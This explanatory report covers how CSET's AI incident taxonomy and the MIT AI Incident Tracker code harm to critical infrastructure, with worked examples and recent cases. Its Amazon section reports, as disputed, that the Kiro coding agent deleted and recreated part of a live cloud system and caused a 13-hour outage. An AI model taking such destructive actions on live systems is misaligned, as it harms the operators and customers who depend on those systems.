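# Harm to critical infrastructure in CSET's taxonomy of AI incidents

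## What does the taxonomy mean by harm to critical infrastructure?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms involving artificial intelligence. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it, and anyone can nominate a news story, academic paper or other public report for inclusion. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, built a taxonomy for the database. The taxonomy is a fixed set of fields that a reader fills in for each incident, covering what the AI system did, who or what was harmed, and how.

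CSET's taxonomy has three separate fields for recording harm to critical infrastructure, meaning the power grids, water systems, transport networks and other systems that the US government treats as vital. Annotators can record damage to infrastructure as a type of harm, list the critical sectors that an incident affected, and note that people's access to critical or public services suffered. The same incident can get a yes in one field and a no in another, so any claim about how often AI has harmed critical infrastructure depends on which field was counted.

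### Why a collection of news reports needs a taxonomy

By June 2023 the AIID held more than 2,500 reports on more than 540 distinct incidents, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), the paper in which CSET set out its approach. Incident numbers had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). The first ten months of 2025 brought more incidents than all of 2024, Booth (2026) reported in TIME.

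Reports like these can't be combined into statistics as they stand, because journalists covering a car crash or a wrongful arrest aren't writing for statisticians. Researchers also disagree about what harm is. Hoffmann and Frase compared the AIID with a similar repository called AIAAIC and found steep growth in both but substantially different totals. They attributed the difference to different definitions and ways of collecting cases. A taxonomy at least makes the definitions explicit, so somebody who disagrees with one can see what difference it makes.

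It can't supply what the reporters left out, though. English-language articles made up more than 99 percent of the AIID's reports in March 2023, newsworthy harms are probably over-represented, and developers rarely publish the technical details of their systems. These gaps may well affect infrastructure more than most subjects. Private companies own much of it in the United States, and managing the risks often depends on their willingness to report cyber incidents and security breaches quickly, even when this could hurt their reputation or legal position, as the Congressional Research Service observed in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). If a water company repairs a fault without telling anyone, newspapers won't report it, so it is unlikely to enter the AIID.

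### What the US government counts as critical

The legal definition of critical infrastructure covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. It dates from 2001 and is still law.

Federal policy groups this infrastructure into 16 sectors. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), names them: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation systems; and water and wastewater. The list is broader than the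 phrase "critical infrastructure" might suggest. For example, it includes commercial facilities, which CISA illustrates with a picture of a stadium.

The list can change. Under the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), the Secretary of Homeland Security recommends to the president which sectors belong on it. The list still had 16 sectors in August 2026, when *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to add AI, including frontier models, data centres and specialised chips. If the government agreed, a failure inside an AI company's data centre could count as an effect on the AI sector. Today an annotator would presumably have to enter it under information technology.

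Many assets in a critical sector are also not critical themselves. When the Department of Homeland Security tried to list individual assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later list, with thresholds for deaths, economic loss and other consequences, held 1,404 assets in May 2021. CSET's sector fields cover whole sectors and have no such thresholds, so a delivery robot stuck on a railway platform and a signal failure across a whole region could both be recorded as "transportation".

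### Two editions and a framework

CSET created the first edition of its taxonomy in 2021, and the AIID includes 100 incidents annotated with it, under the label CSETv0. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would call it emotional distress and therefore harm.

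Hoffmann and Frase drew on this experience for the CSET AI Harm Framework, which they published in July 2023. The framework is a general scheme that any organisation can adapt to its own data. CSET adapted it for the AIID as the second edition of the taxonomy, labelled CSETv1 in the database. The database's page for the first edition opens with a description of the second, and only the fields further down belong to the first.

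CSET developed the newer taxonomy and applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when the work ended, according to its repository notes (CSET 2023, since updated). Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, puts the number at more than 200. The two figures may count different things, since not every incident that CSET annotated met its definition of AI harm, but that is a guess. Either way, CSET annotated less than a quarter of the incident numbers that the AIID had assigned by late 2025, and no events from 2025 or 2026.

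### What makes a case an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase require four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the event or issue and the system's behaviour. If any element is missing, the case is not an AI harm, however bad the outcome.

An entity can be a person, a company or a place, and the taxonomy lists infrastructure as a common example. For tangible harm, the second edition requires an entity that somebody could in principle identify, such as a particular electricity substation.

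CSET illustrates the difference between an event and an issue with a self-driving car whose AI misses a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, because only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the injury. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because nobody was in danger this time but the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later.

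Many infrastructure cases will depend on whether there is a direct link between the AI and the harm. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall. AI powered the train, but staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check, so Hoffmann and Frase class the crash as non-AI harm. They class the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as AI harm, because the AI in Uber's self-driving car struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and recognised the victim late. The AI need not malfunction or be the sole cause. Somebody who deliberately uses a working system to do damage also creates a direct link.

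This test is slightly stricter in some documents than in others. Hoffmann and Frase's glossary requires that the harm *would* not have occurred without the AI's behaviour. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, which lists the second edition's fields, requires only that the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently". For a power cut with several causes, the difference between "would" and "may" could determine whether the test is met.

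The second edition covers machine learning and other contemporary AI techniques, but excludes rule-based algorithms and traditional automation. This exclusion matters for infrastructure because conventional automation has long run pumps, turbines and railway signals. A failure in such equipment could black out a city without counting as an AI harm. Annotators who can't tell which kind of system was involved may answer "maybe".

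The taxonomy also divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as a broken arm, lost income or a wrecked car, is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as psychological distress or a damaged reputation, generally cannot be observed directly. The second edition tracks three kinds of intangible harm, which do not include loss of a service: detrimental content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

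### Where infrastructure appears

The taxonomy treats damage to infrastructure as a tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase place it under physical damage, together with damage to objects and to the natural environment, and say that infrastructure can suffer harm through "destruction, diminished capability, or reduced effectiveness". The last two terms are broad. A communications network that becomes extremely slow while its cables stay intact is plainly less effective, although few people would call it physically damaged. The definition sets no minimum size or duration for the harm.

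The list of affected sectors works differently, and its wording changed between editions. In the first edition, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, annotators record whether the incident "caused harm" to any sector that the US government designates as critical infrastructure. They don't list healthcare just because an AI system operates in a hospital; the incident must have harmed the sector. Read strictly, the wording also excludes near misses, which is odd because the same edition's field for types of harm includes harm "caused or nearly caused". It also doesn't specify what counts as harm to a sector. If a self-driving car injures one pedestrian, for example, it is unclear whether transportation has been harmed or only the pedestrian.

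The question in the second edition is "Which critical infrastructure sectors were affected, if any?", and the field's definition is the same sentence. "Affected" is broader than "harmed": a railway that suspends its trains as a precaution is affected, whether or not it is harmed. The wording no longer refers to the US government, and it doesn't require a direct link to AI. An annotator could therefore enter transportation for the Delhi crash, even though CSET judged that the crash involved no AI harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* gives separate results for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition, and anyone counting affected sectors needs to separate them too.

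The affected sector is also distinct from the sector of deployment, which records where the AI system was in use. For example, someone might use an ordinary image generator to make a fake picture of a collapsed bridge, leading a rail operator to stop its trains and check the bridge. The sector of deployment would probably be information and communication, while the affected sector would be transportation.

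Finally, annotators answer the question "Did this impact people's access to critical or public services", with health care, social services, voting and transportation as examples. This question concerns the effect on users. The Congressional Research Service describes two strands in US policy, protecting assets and keeping essential functions going when some assets are under stress. Infrastructure damage mostly fits the first strand, and the services question fits the second. Damage and loss of access can occur separately, since people may still have water after a pump fails and may lose a service while all the equipment works as designed.

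A real case from the Netherlands shows how widely the answers can differ. The Dutch tax authority used a risk prediction system that led it to wrongly accuse thousands of families of child care benefit fraud, and the families lost their payments. Hoffmann and Frase cite the case as an example of financial loss combined with unequal treatment. The table compares this case with three invented events. Its answers are interpretations of the second edition's wording, and CSET's annotators might have decided differently.

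| Event | Infrastructure damage? | Critical sector affected? | Access to services impaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI controller burns out a pump at a waterworks, and a standby pump takes over | Yes | Yes, water | No |
| Dutch families lose benefits after false accusations of fraud | No | Arguably government services | Yes |
| An AI scheduling system cancels a morning's trains, and no equipment breaks | Arguably, as reduced effectiveness | Yes, transportation | Yes |
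| A scammer uses a cloned voice to take money from an energy company, and supply continues | No | Arguably energy | No |

The word "arguably" appears mostly in the column for sectors. Readers would naturally use that column to count cases of harm to critical infrastructure, but it has the least guidance.

None of these fields records how severe the harm was. The first edition had a separate severity scale, running from "negligible" to "critical", and its top two grades covered regional, national or global disruption. That comes fairly close to the 2001 statute's idea of vital systems. The second edition counts deaths and injuries but has no such scale, so a ten-minute signal fault and a week without trains can produce identical entries in all three places if nobody is hurt. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread for future work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has since built a severity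 scale on CSET's work and added quantifiable criteria.

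## How is an incident coded, step by step?

Editors of the AI Incident Database have to accept a case before an annotator sees it. Under the current editorial guide, they look for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and a role for AI without which the harm "probably would not have occurred in substantially the same way". CSET's annotators worked from the accepted reports and answered a longer set of questions. The order of the questions separates whether anything bad happened from whether AI was responsible for it, two judgements that readers of a news story easily merge.

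### From news reports to a harm level

Annotators begin with eight questions about the setting. They record whether the AI could act on physical objects, whether the case came from the entertainment industry, whether it was only a study of data, and whether anyone had deployed or sold the system. The other four questions cover tests by developers or users, in controlled or operational conditions. Annotators then judge whether one could expect harm in such a setting.

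The answer to the question about physical objects can, oddly, differ between incidents that do the same harm to infrastructure. Under the AI Incident Database's field definitions, it is "yes" for AI in hardware that can change physical objects and "no" for systems that inform, detect, predict or recommend. If a town loses its water because of a pump schedule set by software, the answer is therefore "yes" when the software switched the pumps itself and "no" when it printed the schedule for an engineer to follow.

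Next, annotators decide whether tangible harm occurred, was imminent, or could plausibly happen later, without considering AI. They then decide whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour is directly linked to the harm, and whether an identifiable entity suffered the harm. They use these answers to assign a level: harm event, near miss, harm issue or no AI harm. An annotator who can't decide can choose "unclear" and explain why in a note.

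Similar questions cover intangible harm, but the requirement for who was harmed is looser. A describable group, such as visitors to a park, is enough. These questions include one about access to critical or public services, even though loss of a service is not one of the intangible harms that CSET tracks.

Annotators fill in the descriptive fields last. These include the date and place, the affected critical infrastructure sectors, the numbers of dead and injured, and any abnormal operating conditions, such as a heatwave. Annotators also record how independently the system was working. "Autonomy1" means that it ran without simultaneous human oversight, "Autonomy2" that a person could watch and override it in real time, and "Autonomy3" that it only gave information to a person who made the decision.

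### A worked example: the water pumps

In a fictional example, a town's water company uses software to decide when its pumps run. The software was trained on several years of data on the town's water use. One hot evening it predicts too little demand and leaves a pump off. The table shows how an annotator would probably code this failure and three variations on it.

| What happens | Tangible harm? | AI system? | Direct link? | Identifiable entity? | Level |
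|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure falls, and homes on a hill have no water for three hours | Occurred | Yes | Yes | Yes, the town's water network | Harm event |
| An engineer who is there by chance starts the pump just in time | Imminent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near miss |
| A review finds that the software underestimates demand on hot public holidays, but pressure has always held | Could happen later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Harm issue |
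| A controller that follows fixed rules leaves the pump off, and the homes have no water for three hours | Occurred | No | Yes | Yes | No AI harm |

For the harm event, the annotator would also list water as an affected sector and record that people lost access to a service. The autonomy level would depend on whether anyone was supervising the software.

This case counts as a near miss only because the engineer's presence was unusual. If an alarm calls the engineer out whenever pressure starts to drop, the rescue is routine, and an annotator could reasonably choose "harm issue" instead. Water companies and grid operators have plenty of alarms and standby equipment, so many AI failures there would probably be coded at the lowest level. Some would never reach an annotator, because the current editorial guide requires an actual adverse effect or a credible chain of events that nearly produced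 one, and a flaw that a company finds in a review may be neither.

### What the exclusion of traditional automation removes

The fixed-rule controller causes the same dry taps as the learning software, but its case is excluded. Much existing industrial control works the same way. Typically, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly operates equipment such as pumps and valves, carries out instructions that an engineer wrote in advance, such as starting the second pump when the tank falls below two metres. If the engineer chose the wrong threshold, the harm is directly linked to the technology, but the technology isn't AI.

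CSET's definition of AI also excludes "statistical" and "theoretically derived" algorithms, which makes it harder to decide whether a system qualifies. One water company might forecast demand with a conventional statistical formula and another with a neural network. Both forecasts could be wrong in the same way, but only the neural network clearly counts as AI. Newspapers are unlikely to report which method the company used, so "maybe" will often be the right answer.

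Hoffmann and Frase apply this rule to a widely used equation for estimating kidney function. The equation included a multiplier for race, and a 2019 study in the Mass General Brigham health system showed that it underestimated the risk to African-American patients. Doctors had used it for decades, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people, but CSET doesn't count the case because a formula isn't an AI system.

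The exclusion keeps the data useful for learning about AI. If every badly set controller counted, the data would mostly describe ordinary engineering faults. But because it leaves out failures of older equipment, it can't show whether AI makes infrastructure more or less dependable than the automation it replaces. Hoffmann and Frase let other organisations define AI more broadly when adapting the framework, and a water or energy regulator might well want to.

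### Delhi and Arizona

The Delhi metro crash and the fatal Uber collision in Arizona both involved tangible harm, an AI system and an identifiable victim or damaged object. Their coding differs only on whether the AI was linked to the harm, because CSET traced the Arizona death to the car's AI and the Delhi crash to staff who had left the brakes off.

The Delhi verdict could be disputed, because under the looser "may" wording of the link test, one could argue that a better train would have detected that its brakes were off. CSET evidently meant the test to cover what the AI did, not every safeguard it might have had. That reading seems sensible, because otherwise almost any accident near an AI system would qualify.

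The annotator's answer also depends on someone having reported the details about the brakes. If the articles had mentioned only that a driverless train hit a wall, the annotator would have had little basis for answering "no".

### Checks on the annotators

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the annotations, and CSET picked some at random for a further quality check before publication. Even so, the database includes a warning that mistakes happen.

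A similar exercise suggests how closely careful people agree. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) presents a taxonomy for AI security incidents, with some fields modelled on CSET's. Three of its authors coded five incidents, and their scores on an agreement index averaged 0.71, which they considered good. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, and the paper concluded that language models should only support human annotators. Five incidents is a tiny sample, and the models have improved a lot since.

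### How the MIT tracker rates severity

CSET's procedure takes a lot of human time. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, uses a language model instead, so it can cover every incident in the AIID. It also adds a severity scale, which CSET's second edition lacks.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version of the software, which called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms and classified the risks. In the second, it rated the severity of each kind of harm. It received only a structured list of harms for this step, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The software also stored a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating for the analysis.

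Damage to infrastructure is one of the ten original harm categories, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* now lists 13. Infrastructure damage has its own rating, which runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with 4 meaning severe. The public description of the scale doesn't give the criteria for each level, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative refers users of its incident search to a separate "Harm Severity Framework". The charts alone therefore don't show how many homes would have to lose water, or for how long, before the pump failure moved up a level.

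*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's data from June 2026, in which each type of harm had separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the model inferred from the description. In the pump example, the loss of pressure would be direct infrastructure harm. If a heating plant then shut down for lack of water, that would presumably be indirect harm.

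These numbers only rank cases. A 4 isn't twice as bad as a 2, and Mylius does not claim that a 3 for infrastructure is equivalent to a 3 for privacy. Giudici and colleagues found that infrastructure was among the five types of harm with the most concentrated ratings, and suggested that such categories may deserve a closer look. Concentration measures how unevenly the ratings are distributed, so this finding doesn't mean that infrastructure harm is especially common or severe.

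### How reliable are the ratings?

In April 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20 percent of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's on a five-point scale. Other ratings were further off, in some cases because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

The tracker's website now says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other. The evidence comes from a pilot study of ten incidents, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and rated them separately, using the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus ratings, which the researchers compared with the ratings of eight language models.

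The reviewers did not agree very well. The researchers measured agreement on severity with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two humans scored 0.31, conventionally rated only "fair". Several models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, agreed with the consensus at least that well, so they were "comparable to human experts", but by a low standard.

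The comparison has other weaknesses. The models' score measures agreement with a consensus reached after discussion, while the humans' score measures agreement between two individuals before discussion. Discussion probably corrected some individual mistakes, so the consensus may be easier to match. The humans' score of 0.31 could also understate how well the reviewers agreed. Each incident received ten severity ratings, most of which were probably "negligible", and kappa can be low in such data even when people mostly choose the same answer.

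None of this directly tests the infrastructure ratings. The researchers chose incidents to cover seven broad risk domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors. Infrastructure damage isn't one of them, so the sample may not have included any. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker's main page, still says that a systematic validation study has not been completed. The researchers plan to run a larger study and to reclassify the whole database with the improved model and instructions.

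### Can severity ratings make up for missing detail?

Critics of incident databases complain that the records lack the right fields. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared the AIID with the AIAAIC repository and found that their structures were incompatible and that neither had a field for severity or causes. The paper proposed a standard record with four confidential fields about the person submitting the report and 26 public fields, including the version of the AI application, the sectors affected and the cause.

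For critical digital infrastructure they added a special taxonomy covering the type of incident, the system affected, the cause, the harm and the severity. It has four severity levels, with examples:

- **Low:** minor interruptions and brief slowdowns
- **Moderate:** regional outages and partial loss of service quality
- **High:** significant disruptions and major loss of service quality
- **Critical:** major nationwide outages and complete system failures

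An engineer would find these easier to use than "negligible" or "severe", although the boundary between a "significant" disruption and a regional outage is vague. The categories suit telecommunications and energy best. The failed water pump does not clearly fit any of the affected systems, which include core networks, cloud services and smart meters.

Agarwal and Nene's comparison gives the AIID no fields for location or affected sector, which is a little unfair because CSET's taxonomy has both. But those fields are filled in only for the incidents that CSET annotated, so the criticism is correct for most newer cases. Standard fields were still under discussion in May 2026, when the head of the Responsible AI Collaborative included them in a talk at a US government workshop, titled *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

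The tracker partly addresses the complaint. Every incident gets the same set of ratings, including one for infrastructure, and the model suggests possible causes. When the researchers change the scale, they can also use the model to re-rate the whole database, which would take human annotators years. But the model works only from the submitted reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, found that such records unavoidably leave some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details.

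The tracker's "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a water failure that reporters overlooked gets the same rating as no water failure at all. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, including Mylius, 2026) lists treating missing data as absence of harm among the main problems with raw incident counts. It recommends that analysts decline to give an estimate when the evidence is too weak. The tracker's data includes confidence ratings and notes on missing information, which users could check before taking a low infrastructure rating as evidence of little harm.

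Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based incident records against better data, because California requires companies to report collisions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate from AIID data alone which of six life-cycle phases the problem of self-driving car collisions was in, much as epidemiologists track an outbreak. Their estimates agreed with those based on the mandatory reports hardly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.062. A better severity scale wouldn't have improved the agreement much, since many of the relevant collisions may never have been in the database.

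## Which harms to infrastructure have been recorded?

Transportation is the critical sector harmed most often in CSET's published counts. Among the 100 incidents coded under the first edition of the taxonomy, annotators recorded harm to transportation in 10, healthcare and public health in four, communications in two, government facilities in two and information technology in one, according to the AI Incident Database. The database displays only the five most common answers, so energy, water and every other sector can have at most one incident each.

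These numbers don't add up to a count of incidents, because one incident can harm several sectors. The total could be as low as 10, if every incident harmed transportation, or as high as 30, if no incident harmed more than one sector and each of the 11 sectors not shown had one incident.

Many of the transport cases were probably car crashes rather than failures of a transport network. Annotators tagged nine of the 100 incidents as autonomous driving and recorded a vehicle or mobile robot in 16. Few of the incidents were very serious on CSET's scale. Annotators graded 46 as negligible and six as severe, and at most one can have received the top grade, "critical".

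### Where an AI is used and what it harms

For the second edition, the AI Incident Database has charts of several fields, but no chart of affected critical sectors. Annotators did fill in that field, so somebody could count the answers in the underlying data, but there seems to be no published total. The nearest substitute is the sector of deployment, where the AI was in use. These are the counts for the sectors closest to critical infrastructure:

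| Sector of deployment | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Transportation and storage | 28 | 21 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 |

A quarter of the transport incidents and more than half of those in health fail CSET's test for AI harm. The chart has no row for electricity, gas or water supply, although it includes sectors with only one incident. This suggests annotators found no cases of AI deployed in those utilities.

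The deployment counts don't reliably show which infrastructure was harmed. In the first edition, which has public counts for both fields, 26 incidents involved AI deployed in information and communication, but annotators recorded harm to communications only twice and to information technology once. The deployment category includes search engines and social networks, whose failures can hurt users while the network itself runs normally. The counts for transport are closer, at 13 for deployment and 10 for harm.

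*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists information and communication, transportation, law enforcement and several other sectors as the "most affected" in CSET's data. These names match CSET's deployment categories, so the paper probably confuses the two fields and reports where the AI was used as what it harmed. A reader could conclude from the list that AI had damaged communications dozens of times.

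### An estimate from the MIT tracker

The text accompanying the MIT tracker doesn't give the number of cases of infrastructure damage, and neither do Giudici and colleagues, who analysed the tracker's data on 1,498 incidents from June 2026. But their results allow a rough estimate.

Giudici and colleagues scored each type of harm by how far its ratings lie towards the severe end of the scale. The score is 0.25 if every incident is rated 1, for negligible harm, and raising one incident by one level adds 1/(6 × 1,498), or about 0.00011. Infrastructure scored 0.2514 for direct harm, the second-lowest of the ten types. The difference from 0.25 equals about 13 one-level increases, which could mean 13 incidents rated 2, or about four rated 4. A few ratings of 0 may offset a few more cases, but the total is unlikely to be much above 15.

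The score for environmental damage, 0.2499, supports this reading of the formula because it is almost exactly the value for no harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity*, an older view of the data, reported only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level.

The tracker records direct infrastructure damage in about one percent of incidents at most, while CSET's first edition recorded harm to transportation alone in 10 percent. Different samples may explain part of the gap. The two projects also measured different things, since a sector can be harmed without damage to its infrastructure. The tracker also has so few positive cases that a handful of mistakes by the language model would change its total considerably.

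### What the counts cannot show

None of these figures measures how often AI harms infrastructure. Hoffmann acknowledges that CSET didn't choose its incidents at random, so they don't represent even the AIID as it stood at the time. Hoffmann later drew a random sample of 200 incidents, but sorted them by how the harm came about, such as through misuse or an AI failure, and not by the infrastructure affected.

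The sample is also old. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counted 214 incidents classified under the taxonomy's second edition in September 2024, three months after CSET stopped annotating. These incidents mostly predate the AI agents that now write software and operate computer systems.

The AIID relies on mostly English-language news, which adds a bias that a larger sample wouldn't remove. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, attributes underreporting in critical infrastructure to voluntary participation and the general-purpose design of existing databases.

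Other sources record many more events. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases and identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The AIID and the similar AIAAIC repository supplied the other 2,872. Allmendinger and colleagues also checked 1,901 of the incidents against filings with the US securities regulator and found that the companies involved had reported fewer than 2 percent of them.

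Mengesha and colleagues argue that, because so many AI harms go unreported, even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. The infrastructure figures also seem to be a reasonable lower bound, provided the cases are correctly classified. The absence of energy and water from CSET's charts is weak evidence that AI has done no harm in those sectors.

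### The Lancaster bridge picture

Three recent cases show how much a count of harms to infrastructure would depend on the definition of critical infrastructure harm. CSET hasn't coded any of them, so the codings below are this report's interpretations of CSET's rules.

In December 2025 a picture spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster in north-west England. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake had shaken the area, so the damage was believable. The bridge was intact, but the rail operator, Network Rail, closed the line for about an hour and a half to inspect it, delaying 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*.

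The hardest question for an annotator is whether AI was involved. News reports described the picture as "suspected" AI, and its origin was still unverified two weeks later, according to the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025). The careful answer is "maybe", which would probably make the harm level "unclear".

If somebody did use an image generator, the case looks like a harm event. Network Rail is an identifiable entity, the delays cost it money, and it closed the line because of what the picture showed. The test concerns what actually caused the closure, so it doesn't matter that a skilled person could have faked the same picture by hand. Transportation was an affected sector, and passengers lost access to a service. Infrastructure damage is arguable, because nothing broke but a closed railway line is less effective.

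The event doesn't appear to have an entry in the AIID, but the OECD's monitor lists it as *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services*. The monitor collects news articles automatically and uses a language model to classify each as describing an incident (harm occurred), a hazard (harm could occur) or only complementary information. It labelled the event an incident, on the grounds that the picture disrupted critical infrastructure.

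Ten of the 11 articles listed under the event received the same label. The model classed the other, a BBC report, as complementary information because a chatbot had helped to analyse the picture and had not caused the disruption. The model evidently assessed the wrong AI system. It applied the incident label to a Yahoo article with the same headline. The overall label is reasonable, but anyone counting articles instead of events would include such errors in their count.

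### Amazon's coding tool

Also in December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost its Cost Explorer service in a mainland China region for about 13 hours. The service shows customers what they spend on cloud computing. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, was responsible, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026). Engineers had reportedly let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the system it was working on.

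Amazon disputes this account. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon says the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Amazon's explanation resembles CSET's finding that staff were to blame for the Delhi metro crash, but the cases differ because Kiro reportedly deleted the system, while the Delhi train's AI did nothing to cause the crash. Bad access controls would explain why Kiro was able to delete the system, but Kiro could still be directly linked to the harm, because CSET doesn't require the AI to be the sole cause. Amazon's statement doesn't directly address whether Kiro made the change. If Kiro did, the direct link is fairly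 clear. If an annotator thinks the conflicting accounts leave this open, the answer is "maybe".

The harm was small, but CSET's definition of infrastructure damage sets no minimum. A cloud service that stops working has diminished capability, so an annotator could record infrastructure damage and list information technology as an affected sector. The annotator would clearly answer "no" on access to critical services, because customers lost only a spending report and their own systems kept running. The case would probably count as a harm event in the data.

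The AI Incident Database (AIID) lists this incident as *Incident 1442* (2026). The entry has no CSET coding, only a machine-applied classification from MIT, which names AI as the main cause and a "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. The classification can record only one side of the dispute, though the entry's description reports both.

The OECD's monitor also classifies the outage as an incident, in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool*. The machine-written explanation counts cloud computing as critical infrastructure because many businesses depend on it. That is true of cloud computing in general, but it is a weaker reason to count Cost Explorer. The summary also refers to "at least two outages", though Amazon says the claim of a second one is entirely false.

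### Power swings in data centres

AI can also damage equipment simply by running. When thousands of processors train a model together, they tend to work and pause at the same moments, so a data centre's power demand can rise and fall sharply. These swings are making batteries, generators and cooling units malfunction or wear out early, according to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*. The monitor labels this an incident too, and mentions a possible risk to the wider grid's stability.

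The damage is tangible, and the owner of a ruined generator is identifiable in principle even if nobody has named the company. The direct link to the AI is harder to establish, because CSET's examples mostly concern what a system decides or produces, and here the AI's output might be perfect. Still, the equipment would have lasted longer without the AI workload, so the case arguably passes the test. The worn equipment would then be a harm event and the risk to the grid a harm issue. An annotator could record infrastructure damage and list information technology as an affected sector, but could add energy only if the grid were actually harmed.

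An incident database is a bad place to look for this kind of harm. The AIID's editors want a specific event, and the OECD's summary gives no date, place or company. Hoffmann cites the consequences of AI's energy consumption as an example of harm that rarely occurs in discrete incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call such ongoing harms "standing conditions". Their main example is psychological harm from chatbots, but gradual wear on generators also has no clear beginning and no single day on which it becomes news.

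### What the EU would count

The EU's AI Act sets a much higher threshold. Article 3(49) defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. One is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The other three are death or serious harm to health, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

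"Irreversible" excludes many disruptions. Network Rail reopened its line within two hours, and Amazon restored Cost Explorer the same day. Read literally, the word would exclude even a week-long national blackout, because power is eventually restored. A regulator would presumably still count such a blackout, perhaps because of the deaths it caused. Near misses don't qualify either. Gomez and colleagues point out that the definition requires harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

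| Event | CSET's second edition | OECD monitor | EU serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancaster bridge picture | Harm event if AI made the picture, otherwise not AI harm | Incident | No, the disruption was brief and reversible |
| Amazon outage | Probably a harm event | Incident | No, Amazon restored the service |
| Data-centre power swings | Arguably a harm event, plus a harm issue for the grid | Incident | Not as disruption, but possibly as serious harm to property |

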